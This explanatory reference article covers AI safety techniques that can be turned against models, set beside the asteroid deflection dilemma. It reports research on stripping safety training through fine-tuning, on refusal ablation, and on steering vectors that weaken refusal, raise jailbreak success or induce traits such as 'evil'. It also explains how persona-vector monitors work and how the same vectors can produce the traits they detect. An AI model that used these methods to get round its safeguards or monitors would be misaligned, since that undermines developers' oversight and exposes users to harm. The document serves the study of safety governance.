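# AI Safety Tools That Can Be Turned Against Models, and How to Govern Them

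## What it means to turn a safety tool against a model

Researchers have developed many techniques for making AI models safer, including some that correct bad behaviour and others that provoke it in tests before a model is released. Several of these techniques can also make a model less safe. A method that strengthens a model's habit of refusing dangerous requests can usually weaken that habit too, and an attacker can use a program designed to help developers find a model's failures. Technology that can be used for both protection and harm is called *dual use*. In asteroid defence, a version of this problem is known as the *deflection dilemma*, because a technology that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it.

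Activation steering, refusal ablation, model editing and automated red teaming are the AI techniques that raise the problem most sharply. All four are easier to understand with a rough picture of how a language model works and where its safety comes from.

### Where a model's safety comes from

A language model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing units with connections between them. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that sets its strength. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the network makes fewer mistakes. The weights stay fixed after training ends. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes internally while it processes a text, so they change with every text. Some traits and behaviours correspond to a *direction* in the space of activations, roughly a fixed pattern that is strong when the model shows the behaviour and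 weak when it does not.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, describes how developers make a model in stages. In pre-training, they train a network on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but has not yet been taught how to behave. Post-training then shapes its behavior. Developers may train it further on chosen examples, the simplest form of *fine-tuning*, or use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare the model's answers and training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to turn down harmful requests, which is called *refusal*. Many developers also add filters that check the model's inputs and outputs. A *safeguard* is anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm, whether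 it is trained into the weights or added around the model.

Safeguards trained into a model's weights are easier to remove than they look. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, collects several of the experiments. Fine-tuning on a few hostile examples weakened a model's safety training, and so did fine-tuning on harmless data. Another team undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Llama 2 is several generations old, but Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, still describe post-training as a shallower layer than pre-training. Further training can reverse the changes post-training makes to the weights, whereas a model cannot produce information that its developer kept out of pre-training unless someone supplies it later.

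### Open-weight and hosted models

Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run them on their own machines and alter them. A *hosted model* stays on the servers of its developer or another provider, and users send it text and get text back. The host can filter requests, watch for abuse, close accounts and repair a fault for everyone at once. Whoever runs an open-weight model decides whether to use any filter. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that someone who holds the weights, or who can fine-tune the model through an interface, is in much the same position as its designer. This includes anyone who has stolen the weights.

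Releasing a model's weights also cannot be undone. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, notes that a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. After release, the company no longer sees who uses the model or for what, and a copy that one person has stripped of its safeguards can reach a great many others. The framework adds that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so at the frontier the risk lies mainly with well-resourced actors. The protection against everyone else is partly a short delay, since *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the proprietary frontier.

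Hosting a model does not fully protect it either. In one of the studies in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, researchers removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning interface its developer offered. Openness also contributes to safety. Tse and colleagues note that some research into the inner workings of models requires access to the weights, and that outside testers can imitate an attack more realistically when they have the same materials as the attacker.

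### What the four tools do

*Activation steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the model's activations while it runs, which strengthens or weakens the behaviour linked to that direction. *Refusal ablation*, which hobbyists call abliteration, removes the direction linked to refusing requests, so the model stops refusing. *Model editing* makes a small, calculated change to the weights to alter a chosen fact or behaviour. *Automated red teaming* uses one AI system to search for inputs that make another misbehave.

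Steering, ablation and editing require access to a model's internals, so an outsider can normally apply them only to open-weight models. Automated red teaming only requires sending text and reading the reply, so it also works on hosted models.

### Why control is neutral

None of these tools contains a definition of good behaviour, so the user supplies the target. Ball and Hackemann likewise call alignment methods in general, the techniques for making a model act on its makers' intentions, "purpose-agnostic tools". Some developers of those methods said so early. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues warned that anyone who can optimise for "harmless" can "flip the sign" and generate harmful systems. Later that year, *Constitutional AI* introduced a way for a model to criticise and revise its own answers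 against written principles. In that paper, Bai's group at the company Anthropic wrote that whatever makes it easier to train a model that behaves as its creators intend also makes it easier to train "pernicious systems".

The remark about the sign had a history behind it. In 2019 a team at OpenAI had flipped one by mistake.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach GPT-2, a language model with 774 million weights, to follow human taste. The motive was safety: a company post, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), described the aim as moving safety techniques closer to machines that talk with people. In one experiment the model continued passages from books, and the researchers wanted the continuations positive and happy. Hired labellers saw four possible continuations of a passage and picked the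 best. From about 5,000 such choices the team trained a reward model, a second network that gives any continuation a score r. They then trained GPT-2 to earn high values of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

where x is the passage and y the continuation. The original model gives that continuation the probability ρ, and the model in training gives it the probability π. The subtracted term is a penalty for straying from the original model's language, and β sets how strong the penalty is. (Its average is β times the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.) Without the penalty the model drifts into high-scoring gibberish. With it the method worked well, and labellers preferred the trained model's text to the original's 88% of the time.

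Then a routine code reorganisation introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. Ziegler and colleagues write that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model pursued negative text while still writing natural language. The instructions had told labellers to treat sexually explicit material as strongly negative, even when its tone was cheerful. The model quickly learned to write nothing else, even when the passage it started from was innocent, and the researchers called the result "maximally bad output". They were asleep while the model trained and discovered the problem only when the run had finished.

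Their account takes a little untangling, because a reversed penalty on its own would have rewarded the model for straying. The reading that fits the outcome is that the bug reversed the whole of R, penalty included, and then reversed the penalty a second time, which put it right. The paper also gives the form of the ideal model for a known reward:

π(y|x) ∝ ρ(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

Each continuation keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score, r. Changing r to -r, with everything else the same, makes that factor shrink as the score rises. Fluent sentences remain likely, but the method now favours the ones labellers would have rated worst, using their judgments about what to avoid as a target.

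This happened to a small model, seven years ago, inside the developer's own training system, so it is not evidence that an outsider could do the same. It does show that a method that runs on a score needs only a small change to work in the opposite direction. Chemists have made the same reversal on purpose. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug discovery, describes how researchers changed a drug-design model's scoring to reward predicted toxicity, then published the result as a warning. The model proposed many molecules it predicted to be toxic, though nobody made or tested any of them.

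A neutral method can still be easier to use in one direction than the other. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that unrestricted systems are intrinsically easier to build than aligned ones, because guardrails depend on a shifting social consensus and an unrestricted system can do without one. This is an argument from principle about hypothetical superintelligent systems, but the $200 bill for Llama 2 suggests the same asymmetry. The neutrality argument barely applies to some safety methods. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung single out robustness research, which tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when the inputs are strange or hostile. Such research does not choose the behaviour, so they see no comparably direct path from it to catastrophic misuse. But a perfectly robust model with badly chosen goals would be hard to redirect.

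### Three outcomes

A safety tool turned against a model can leave it in different states. The public worries mostly about a model that has lost its safeguards. Such a model does what users ask, including things it would once have refused, so the harm depends on who is asking. Someone with ordinary questions may notice no difference.

A model can also acquire a harmful disposition, so that it deceives or abuses its own users even though they asked for nothing of the kind. GPT-2 with its sign reversed is an example, since it produced harmful text in response to harmless passages.

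Finally, whoever controls a model can make it serve their own interests, for example by making it withhold political facts, without changing its refusals or its polite tone. Ball and Hackemann fear that states and developers will do this.

The three outcomes call for different tests. A list of dangerous requests will reveal missing safeguards, but it can miss a harmful disposition that shows up only in ordinary conversation. A model that serves its controller may pass tests of both kinds unless the tester knows which subject the controller cares about. Refusal ablation is meant only to remove safeguards, whereas steering and editing can in principle produce any of the three outcomes.

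### Misuse and accident

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) covers the intentional use of AI to cause harm, which it distinguishes from the unintended harms that AI safety research had mostly studied. Tse and colleagues make the same distinction for open-weight models, and the accidents they describe deserve as much attention as the attacks. A firm that fine-tunes a model on its own harmless data may weaken the safety training without knowing it. A flaw in a popular base model carries over into the products that other firms build on it, and a fix reaches only those who install it.

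The sign error was an accident, but it produced the kind of model a saboteur would have wanted. The cause still matters because accidents and deliberate misuse need different remedies. People who cause accidents would like to know about them, so warnings and safety tests after every round of fine-tuning help. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any labeller stop a training run that had gone wrong, much as Toyota workers can pull a cord to halt production. Someone who misuses a tool deliberately will ignore the warnings and skip the tests, so only a lack of access or a model that resists the change will hinder them.

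Not every harm fits the division. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point to structural risks, which can arise without anyone making a mistake or acting maliciously. One example is the pressure on rival militaries to build autonomous weapons because each fears that the other will.

### Build, publish, restrict or withhold

Someone who has thought of such a tool must decide whether to build it and, if they do, whether to publish, restrict or withhold it. Publishing an equation helps an attacker less than publishing working code, which helps less than releasing an altered model that is ready to run. Restricting usually means *vetted access*, where the owner gives the tool only to users whose identity and purpose have been checked. Withholding keeps the tool from defenders too, and it protects only until another group finds the same thing. Brundage and colleagues asked researchers to let possible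 misuse influence what they work on, and proposed exploring risk assessment before publication in areas of special concern. Much of that assessment depends on *marginal risk*, the harm a tool makes possible beyond what an attacker could do without it.

Even careful researchers overlook how a safety tool could be turned against a model. In 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues urged laboratories to share alignment data, the records of which answers people prefer, and planned to release their own. They acknowledged that language models could do harm but said no such argument seemed to apply to the data. Yet they warn about flipping the sign in the very next section, with a footnote on the 2019 bug, which reversed exactly this sort of data. They may well have been right to favor sharing. They thought that a wide community able to check results was the only convincing way to deal with safety failures,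 and preference data may add little to what an attacker already has. But the case for sharing has to rest on those benefits and the marginal risk, rather than on the claim that the data could do no harm.

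## The asteroid deflection dilemma and the questions it raises

In the early 1990s, astronomers were already arguing about whether to build asteroid deflection technology, which could protect Earth but which others could misuse. The astronomer Carl Sagan made the worry famous, but Dandridge Cole, an American aerospace engineer, had raised the possibility of asteroid weapons in the early 1960s. He and Donald Cox described it in their 1964 book *Islands in Space*. Christian Ruhl, a researcher at the philanthropic adviser Founders Pledge, knows of no mention earlier than Cole's. He traces the history in the organization's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* (2024), a reply to Sagan.

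Sagan's best-known opponent was the physicist Edward Teller, who wanted to develop and test nuclear defences against asteroids. David Morrison, in *An Uneasy Alliance Over Defending the Earth* (2009), recalls that the two men were bitter opponents on nuclear policy but agreed that the hazard was real and that the first step should be a survey of dangerous asteroids. They disagreed about what to build. Sagan liked to tell the story of Camarina, a Greek city in Sicily whose people drained a marsh to improve public health. The marsh had also kept their enemies out, and the city fell after it was drained.

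### Why Sagan and Ostro wanted to wait

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, made the case in full, starting with how rare dangerous impacts are. An asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across would strike with the energy of 100,000 megatons of TNT, end agriculture for a time and probably kill more than a billion people. They estimated that impacts that disrupt civilisation come a few hundred thousand years apart on average. When they need a single number, they use 500,000 years, or odds of 5,000 to 1 against one in any given century. Byers and Boley (2023), in *Planetary Defence*, still give the same interval for asteroids more than a kilometre across.

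Any method that can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can push another onto one. Sagan and Ostro had in mind a series of nuclear explosions just above the asteroid's surface, each of 20 megatons or less. A single big explosion would not work because a sudden change in speed of more than about a metre per second would break the asteroid apart. They concede that aiming an asteroid at Earth is harder than deflecting one, but say it is not orders of magnitude harder. For example, they and two colleagues calculated that in 2070, explosions totalling only about 60 megatons could redirect the asteroid 1991 OA into Earth. For comparison, the largest nuclear weapon ever tested had a yield of about 50 megatons.

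An attacker also needs a suitable asteroid. In 1994 astronomers knew of about 100 that were roughly a kilometre across, and Sagan and Ostro estimated that only about one of these a century would pass close enough to use. But they thought about 2,000 existed in total. At the same rate, that many would provide about twenty candidates a century, or one every five years. This fits their warning that with a full survey, an attacker might need only a few years to find an asteroid, alter its orbit and send it into Earth.

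They cite Hitler as an example of someone who would do such a thing, because in 1945 he ordered the destruction of what his own people needed to survive. They also list religious fanatics and careless technicians. They can imagine no international control reliable enough for a threat of this size, and they dismiss as wildly unrealistic the idea of giving the technology to many nations so that each could check the others.

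Waiting, by contrast, seemed to have almost no downside. A survey would probably find a dangerous asteroid decades or even centuries before it hit, leaving time to build a defence. Later technology would also probably be cheaper and safer. So they recommended starting a survey at once, at a cost of about $300 million over 30 years, and putting off work on deflection until the survey found a threat.

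Sagan and Ostro acknowledge that this advice has a drawback, because the survey that protects Earth also gives attackers a catalogue of asteroids. They accepted that risk because nobody can prepare for an asteroid that nobody has seen, and because an attacker would still need rockets and explosives to move one. By 2023, according to Byers and Boley, astronomers had found well above 90 per cent of the near-Earth objects a kilometre or more across.

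### The break-even calculation

The argument comes down to comparing two probabilities. With one natural impact every 500,000 years, the chance of one in a given century is

p = 100 / 500,000 = 1/5,000, or 0.02%.

Let m be the chance per century that having the technology early causes an impact of the same size, whether through malice or by accident. Suppose, as generously as possible to early development, that the technology would stop every natural impact and that people who waited would stop none. Building early then reduces the total risk only if

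m < p = 1/5,000.

If early development adds more risk than that, it is the worse choice. Nautilus, retelling Sagan's reasoning, gives the same rate over a shorter period, a 1 in 10,000 chance of needing the technology in any 50 years. In its account, Sagan thought the chance of misuse was almost certainly larger.

Waiting is not the same as never building, though, and people who wait would still stop any asteroid that gave them enough notice. Let w be the share of natural impacts that would arrive with too little warning to build a defence from scratch. Only those impacts count in favour of building early, so the condition becomes

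m < w × p.

If one impact in ten came without enough warning, early development would be worse than waiting whenever the risk of misuse was above 1 in 50,000 a century. Sagan and Ostro thought this fraction, w, was close to zero for asteroids, which would make almost any risk of misuse too high.

In *The Worst Case*, the philosopher Joel Marks (2022) argues that the case for waiting fails here. An object the size of the one that killed the dinosaurs, about 10 kilometres across, might not be detectable until it was as close to the Sun as Jupiter is. It could then reach Earth in less than a year, and preparing an interception mission from scratch would take far longer. Marks also doubts that waiting would bring a safer technology, since anything strong enough to move a large object could probably be misused too.

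Sagan and Ostro had made an exception for comets, which can arrive with only a few months' warning and which they thought might make up as much as a quarter of the serious hazard. But they judged a defence against such comets to be beyond the world's means and more dangerous than the comets themselves. If that quarter is treated as a share of impacts, and an early programme could stop all of them, then w is 1/4 and the threshold is 1 in 20,000 a century. This is still an argument for preparing early, but it leaves less room for misuse than the simple comparison did.

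The survey has lowered p too, at least for the next hundred years. *Enabling planetary defense* (Kendal, Kujawa and Lubin, 2026) reports that most surveys suggest no object of a kilometre or more will hit Earth in that period. Marks objects that finding asteroids does not remove any of them and only changes what people know. That is true, but a decision about whether to build a deflector now can rest only on current knowledge, which is that most of the large asteroids will miss.

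The calculation lacks a value for m. Sagan and Ostro call the annual probability of misuse unknown but probably much higher than that of a natural impact, and they offer no estimate. Invented numbers can illustrate how likely misuse would have to be. If there were a 1 in 100 chance that somebody would attempt an attack during a century, and a 1 in 50 chance that the attempt would succeed, m would be 1 in 5,000, exactly the break-even point in the simple version. Neither figure sounds absurd for a world that has the technology, but no evidence supports either one.

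### Ruhl's reply

Ruhl disputes both. One of his arguments is that a defender can send an asteroid almost anywhere except Earth, while an attacker has to hit Earth, which is a very small target in the space around it. A technology precise enough for defence may therefore be far too imprecise for attack.

A rule of thumb from Byers and Boley makes it possible to put a rough size on the difference. To move an asteroid's closest approach by one Earth radius, the change in speed must be about

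Δv = 3.5 cm/s ÷ T,

where T is the number of years between the push and the approach. With ten years in hand, that is 3.5 millimetres per second. Now take an asteroid that would have passed Earth at the distance of the Moon, about 60 Earth radii away. With the same ten years, an attacker would need about 21 centimetres per second, or 60 times as much. The rule covers small pushes along the asteroid's path and ignores a good deal, but it suggests that Sagan and Ostro's claim about effort depends on the choice of asteroid. If an asteroid is going to pass within a few Earth radii anyway, attack costs only a few times as much as defence. Few large asteroids come that close, so the attacker may have a long wait.

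The push must also be accurate. RAND, the American research organisation, examined asteroids as weapons in an appendix to *Space Weapons, Earth Wars* (2002). It found that an error of only about 1 per cent in the push could move the point of impact by about 1,000 kilometres, and that hitting a particular large target would require control to within one part in 10,000. Accuracy matters much less to someone who wants to end civilisation than to a general with a chosen target, because a large enough asteroid will end civilisation wherever it lands.

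Ruhl also argues that the attack would be slow and hard to hide. Even at 240,000 miles per hour, the speed of the fastest known asteroid, an asteroid would take more than 24 days to cover the average distance from Mars to Earth. RAND estimated that an attack would take months from decision to impact. Other countries could see the asteroid coming and deflect it, and the attacker would then have to aim it at the small target again each time. An attack that takes months is also a poor way to win a war, since the political dispute behind it may have changed by the time the asteroid hits.

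Finally, an attacker could use cheaper weapons. A country able to redirect a large asteroid could build nuclear weapons, and probably has them already. RAND thought the effort needed for asteroid weapons would make the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, look relatively modest. It also doubted that anybody would believe a threat to cause a mass extinction. Ruhl argues that contagious biological weapons would be far simpler for terrorists who want to kill as many people as possible. He considers one of his own arguments weak, that armed forces rarely want maximum destruction. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons of doubtful military use, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo seems to have had something close to human extinction in mind.

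Cheaper weapons make an attempt less likely, while poor aim, long warning and push-back make success less likely. Suppose that each of these two invented probabilities falls tenfold, to 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 500. Then m is 1 in 500,000, a hundredth of the simple threshold. Early development would still be the worse choice if fewer than one natural impact in a hundred arrived too soon for a program started late to prevent it. Ruhl may therefore be right that misuse is unlikely, but that doesn't show that anyone should develop deflection early. He doesn't claim that it does, and concludes only that donors have better things to fund than preventing asteroid weapons.

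The only deflection anyone has carried out supports him. In September 2022 NASA's DART mission crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 170 metres across, and changed its orbit around a larger companion. Byers and Boley calculate that a 500-kilogram craft hitting at 6.6 kilometres per second should change the asteroid's speed by about a millimetre per second. An equally dense asteroid a kilometre across would have about 200 times the mass, so the same collision would change its speed by less than a hundredth of a millimetre per second. DART showed that deflection works, but it did not make the attack on Earth that Sagan and Ostro described much more feasible. Kendal and colleagues, writing four years later, say practical constraints have mostly discredited early concerns about asteroid weapons.

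### What the reply leaves standing

The argument about push-back holds only if other countries have the means to push an asteroid away, ready or nearly ready. If every other country had followed Sagan and Ostro's advice to wait, a single country that ignored it might face no opposition. Ruhl's reassurance works best in a world where several powers can deflect asteroids. Sagan and Ostro thought that arrangement unrealistic, so their disagreement with Ruhl here is more about politics than orbits.

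Smaller asteroids are harder to find. Astronomers know nearly all those large enough to threaten civilisation, but Byers and Boley estimate that only about 30 per cent of those between 140 metres and a kilometre across had been found by 2023, and a 140-metre asteroid could devastate a region. In July 2019 observers spotted an asteroid 57 to 130 metres wide one day before it passed within 65,000 kilometres of Earth. RAND warned that even an advanced country has little chance of diverting a large asteroid if it is noticed late. The nuclear blasts used to redirect an asteroid might also go unseen. Sagan and Ostro asked who would pay to watch for them 300 million kilometres away, and whether an attacker could hide them behind the asteroid. Ruhl himself notes that an attacker could make a large object harder to push away by breaking it into many pieces.

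The points about motive don't apply to accidents. Kendal and colleagues still consider it a legitimate risk that a well-meant deflection could send an asteroid through a *keyhole*, a small region of space where the planet's gravity bends its path so that it hits Earth on a later pass. Even a deflection that goes as planned can put other countries at risk, because the predicted point of impact may cross them before it leaves the Earth. Marks gives the example of an American mission that would move the point from the United States through Moscow.

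Sabotage also avoids the difficulty of aiming an asteroid. In an appendix, Ruhl considers a group that breaks into the computers of a mission already trying to deflect a real threat. The group would only have to make the mission fail. He thinks this would matter only on the rare occasions when a large asteroid was on its way, and that protection could wait until then. The case is still relevant to other technologies, because an attacker can do harm by disabling a system that people rely on for protection.

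Ruhl acknowledges that the risk may grow if people settle the solar system. Mining companies might then move asteroids routinely, and a colony on Mars could attack Earth without suffering the climate effects. He still thinks an asteroid attack would be unlikely, because asteroids would make poor weapons and a civilisation with that much energy would have better ones.

### Five questions for a protective tool

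Neither side in this dispute offers a test for other technologies. The five questions below are this reference's own summary of the points on which the two sides' conclusions depend. They do not produce a numerical estimate, but they show what an estimate would have to be based on.

1. *Is misuse as easy as use?* For asteroids it is harder, because nearly every direction leads away from Earth. Other tools may have no such geometry on their side. Someone who can add a direction to a model's activations can subtract it with the same arithmetic. The answer also depends on what the attacker wants, since a person who would be content with any disaster needs much less precision than one who wants a particular result.

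2. *What must the user possess?* An asteroid attack takes heavy rockets, powerful explosives, precise tracking and a suitable asteroid. A deflection programme would supply most of that, and the survey supplies the asteroid. It helps to list the ingredients separately, because publishing one of them does little harm while the others stay scarce. For steering, ablation and editing the main ingredient is a model's weights, which developers of open-weight models have already handed out.

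3. *Can misuse be seen and undone?* Ruhl's case leans heavily on the months during which astronomers could watch an asteroid coming and governments could respond. Take away the warning, or the means to respond, and much of his reassurance goes too. The question covers accidents as well as attacks. For AI models the answer depends largely on whether the model is hosted or open-weight.

4. *Can development wait?* Sagan and Ostro could recommend delay because they expected decades of notice, and Marks rejects it because a comet might give less than a year. Delay also has to buy something, such as a safer design or better controls, and it buys little if a rival builds the same thing in the meantime. AI developers seldom have anything like an asteroid's warning time, since people are already using the models whose faults these tools are supposed to find or correct.

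5. *What could an attacker use instead?* This is the question of marginal risk. An asteroid could do more damage than any bomb and still add almost nothing to the danger from a country that has a nuclear arsenal. But the answer can go out of date. If governments made biological weapons much harder to obtain, asteroid weapons would look less pointless to the few people who want destruction on that scale. In the same way, a tool that gives attackers little today may give them more once developers have closed the easier routes.

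## Activation steering

Activation steering does not change a model's weights, so it needs no retraining and developers can turn it off at any time. It is also the clearest example of a neutral control, meaning one that can be used for good or harm.

### Finding a direction and adding it

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers computes a list of several thousand numbers for every token. Call the list at one layer h. To find the direction for a trait such as flattery, researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in the trait and in as little else as possible, for example flattering and candid answers to the same questions. They run the model on both sets, record the activations and subtract one average from the other:

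v = (average h with the trait) − (average h without it)

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. Any other consistent difference between them stays in v, so a careless choice of texts produces a direction that mixes the trait with something else. To steer the model, the user adds a multiple of v to the activations:

h' = h + αv

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets whether the trait grows or shrinks.

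Lists of two numbers are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the averages are (5, 4) with the trait and (2, 0) without it. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by that length gives v = (0.6, 0.8). Now take a token with h = (3, 1). The component of h along v measures how strongly the trait is present:

h · v = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6

With α = 2, h' is (4.2, 2.6) and the component rises to 4.6. With α = −2, h' is (1.8, −0.6) and the component falls to 0.6. Because v has length 1, steering changes the component by exactly α and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged. Whether the trait gets stronger or weaker depends only on the sign of α.

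This holds exactly for the component but only roughly for behaviour, because later layers process the altered numbers in complicated ways. A very strong push usually produces gibberish. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) steered three open-weight models towards and away from traits such as power-seeking. Steering weakened the safeguards of two Qwen models mainly when α was positive, but it weakened those of Llama 3.1 8B whether α was positive or negative.

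### Protective uses

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a way to automate the search for directions. The user names a trait and describes it in ordinary language. A program then writes prompts that draw out the trait and its opposite, and subtracts the model's average activations for the opposite from those for the trait. The researchers tried this on two open-weight models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, mostly for evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up).

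Developers can use such a vector to monitor a model. The component of the model's activations along the vector tends to rise before the model starts a bad answer, so developers can use it to get advance warning or to watch for drift during a long conversation or a training run. They can also use the vector to screen training data. In a large collection of real conversations, this method identified samples that would make a model more sycophantic or more likely to fabricate information, including some that another AI model had failed to flag.

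The vector can also be used to correct a model. When the researchers had trained a model on data that gave it a bad trait, subtracting the vector while the model ran largely reversed the change but also made the model less capable. Adding the vector *during* training worked better. Training adjusts the weights until the model fits its data. If the vector already produces the trait found in the data, training changes the weights less in that direction, and the model lacks the trait once the researchers remove the vector. This method reduced scores on a standard test of general knowledge little or not at all.

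In later work, Anthropic looked for a direction that corresponds to a model's ordinary character as a helpful assistant. Researchers recorded the activations of three open-weight models, with 27 to 70 billion weights, while the models played 275 characters, including an editor and a ghost. They calculated the direction by subtracting the average activations for these characters from the average for the assistant. Steering the models towards the assistant made it harder to talk them into harmful roles. Steering them away made them more willing to adopt new identities, and some invented human pasts for themselves.

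Constant steering can reduce a model's performance, so the researchers steered only when the component left its normal range. If v in the worked example were the assistant direction and the normal range began at 2, this method would leave a component of 2.6 unchanged and raise a component of 0.6 to 2. The method cut harmful responses to role-playing attacks by roughly half without lowering scores on capability tests.

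Monitors that use trait vectors may become less reliable as the model moves away from its default character, which is when developers most want them to work. Researchers usually extract the vectors while the model is in that default character, and *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that a model represents the same trait differently when it plays another character.

### Why a detector can also induce the trait

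Anthropic tested its persona vectors by adding them to models' activations. Adding the "evil" vector made the models talk about unethical acts, and adding the hallucination vector made them make up information. The experiment showed that monitoring these vectors measures the right traits, but it also showed how to produce those traits.

A monitor computes h · v, the dot product of the model's activation h and the trait's direction v, and raises an alarm when the result is high. Steering adds a multiple of v to h, which raises the same result. If the later layers use that component to produce the behaviour, raising it will bring the behaviour about. But a direction can predict a trait without causing it, as a barometer predicts rain, and then steering along it won't produce the trait.

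In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the directions that work best for detecting a concept with those that work best for steering. The directions they tested ranged from a statistically refined detector to the plain difference of averages. They tested them for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, holding side effects on unrelated text equal. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference than the best directions for detecting were.

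This can happen with the toy numbers, where the averages differed by (3, 4). Suppose that among texts of the same kind, the first number has a variance of 9 and the second a variance of 1, and the two vary independently. The best detector divides each difference by that number's variance, which gives weights of 3/9 and 4/1, or about 0.33 and 4. It nearly ignores the first number because that number is noisy. But the first number is still a large part of how the two kinds of text differ, so a push that leaves it out makes only part of the change from one kind to the other.

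A developer who used this gap to publish a detector that is useless for steering would gain little protection. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) found that learned detectors often rely on directions with little effect on the model's output, and that removing those directions made the detectors much better at steering while they still detected well. Anyone with the model and two sets of texts can also compute the plain difference themselves.

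### Weakening refusal without meaning to

Steering can weaken refusal even when it is done for an unrelated purpose, as in most of the uses above. *The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with vectors that were not chosen to affect safety. Some were random directions. The others came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks activations down into thousands of *features*, many of which correspond to a recognisable concept such as the Portuguese language. Developers steer with such features because they can tell which concept they are strengthening.

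The researchers tested models from four families, ranging in size from 3 to 70 billion weights, on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public set of tests. Without steering, the models complied with none of the requests. Another AI model judged the answers and counted nonsense as safe. People checked 100 answers it had marked as harmful and agreed with it on 94.

Random steering raised compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the request. In the larger test, which applied 1,000 random directions to all 100 requests, Llama 3.1 8B complied 4.6% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 3.8%. At the strength used, the Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by less than one percentage point, so its compliance was not simply incoherent output from a broken model.

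Steering with meaningful features was no safer than steering in random directions. Of 1,000 features tried on Llama 3.1 8B, 817 defeated refusal on at least one request. The number that did so on five or more was 353 according to the paper's text, but 668 according to a figure caption. The strongest feature worked on 35 of the 100 requests, and the strongest ones tended to represent innocuous concepts, such as verbs expressing possibility. A feature that defeated refusal on one request usually failed to do so on others. That limits the damage from any single feature, but it also makes screening difficult, because a feature can pass a short test and still defeat refusal on a request the test left out. A harmless-sounding feature also defeated refusal through a public steering service at its default settings.

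A developer would have little reason to add random directions to a product, but might want the two vectors studied in *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026). One made the model less likely to refuse innocent questions, and the other made it answer in JSON, a format that other software can read. The attacker could only send text and had no access to the vectors.

On Llama 3 8B, the first vector reduced refusals of harmless questions from 2% to 0%, but it also raised compliance with 400 undisguised harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%. The formatting vector had a smaller effect, raising compliance on Llama 2 7B from 0% to 11.5%. Xiong and colleagues found that both vectors changed the model's choice of words most at the start of an answer, where refusals normally begin. Once the model has started in a helpful tone or opened a block of JSON, it tends to continue.

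Both papers tested fairly small or old models, but the problem persists in newer ones. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Qwen3.5-27B. They found that steering with vectors taken from a model fine-tuned on insecure code led to harmful answers on unrelated subjects, somewhat more often than the fine-tuning itself had. Vectors from fine-tuning on secure code had no comparable effect.

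### Overlap with the refusal direction

A possible explanation is that many steering vectors happen to point partly against refusal. If refusal corresponded to the direction r = (1, 0) in the worked example, its overlap with v would be v · r = 0.6. (For directions of length 1, this overlap is the *cosine similarity*, which runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.) Steering with α = −2, meant only to reduce the trait, would also lower the refusal component by 1.2, from 3 to 1.8.

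Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, looked for this pattern in six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion weights. They made vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, and found the refusal direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. They then measured how often the steered models complied with harmful requests, sent either plainly or with one of two simple *jailbreaks*, wordings meant to get around refusal.

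Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of these attacks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50. The success rate usually changed by less than 15 points for plain requests, but often by more than 30 for jailbreaks. A trait's name was a poor predictor of its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models easier to attack, as one would expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs made them harder to attack.

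Overlap was a much better predictor. For the jailbreak that showed the pattern most clearly, it explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects in five of the six models, but almost none in the smallest model. The relationship was steepest in the largest model, Qwen2.5 32B, where a 0.1 decrease in a vector's cosine similarity was associated with an increase in attack success of about 19 more points per unit of steering strength.

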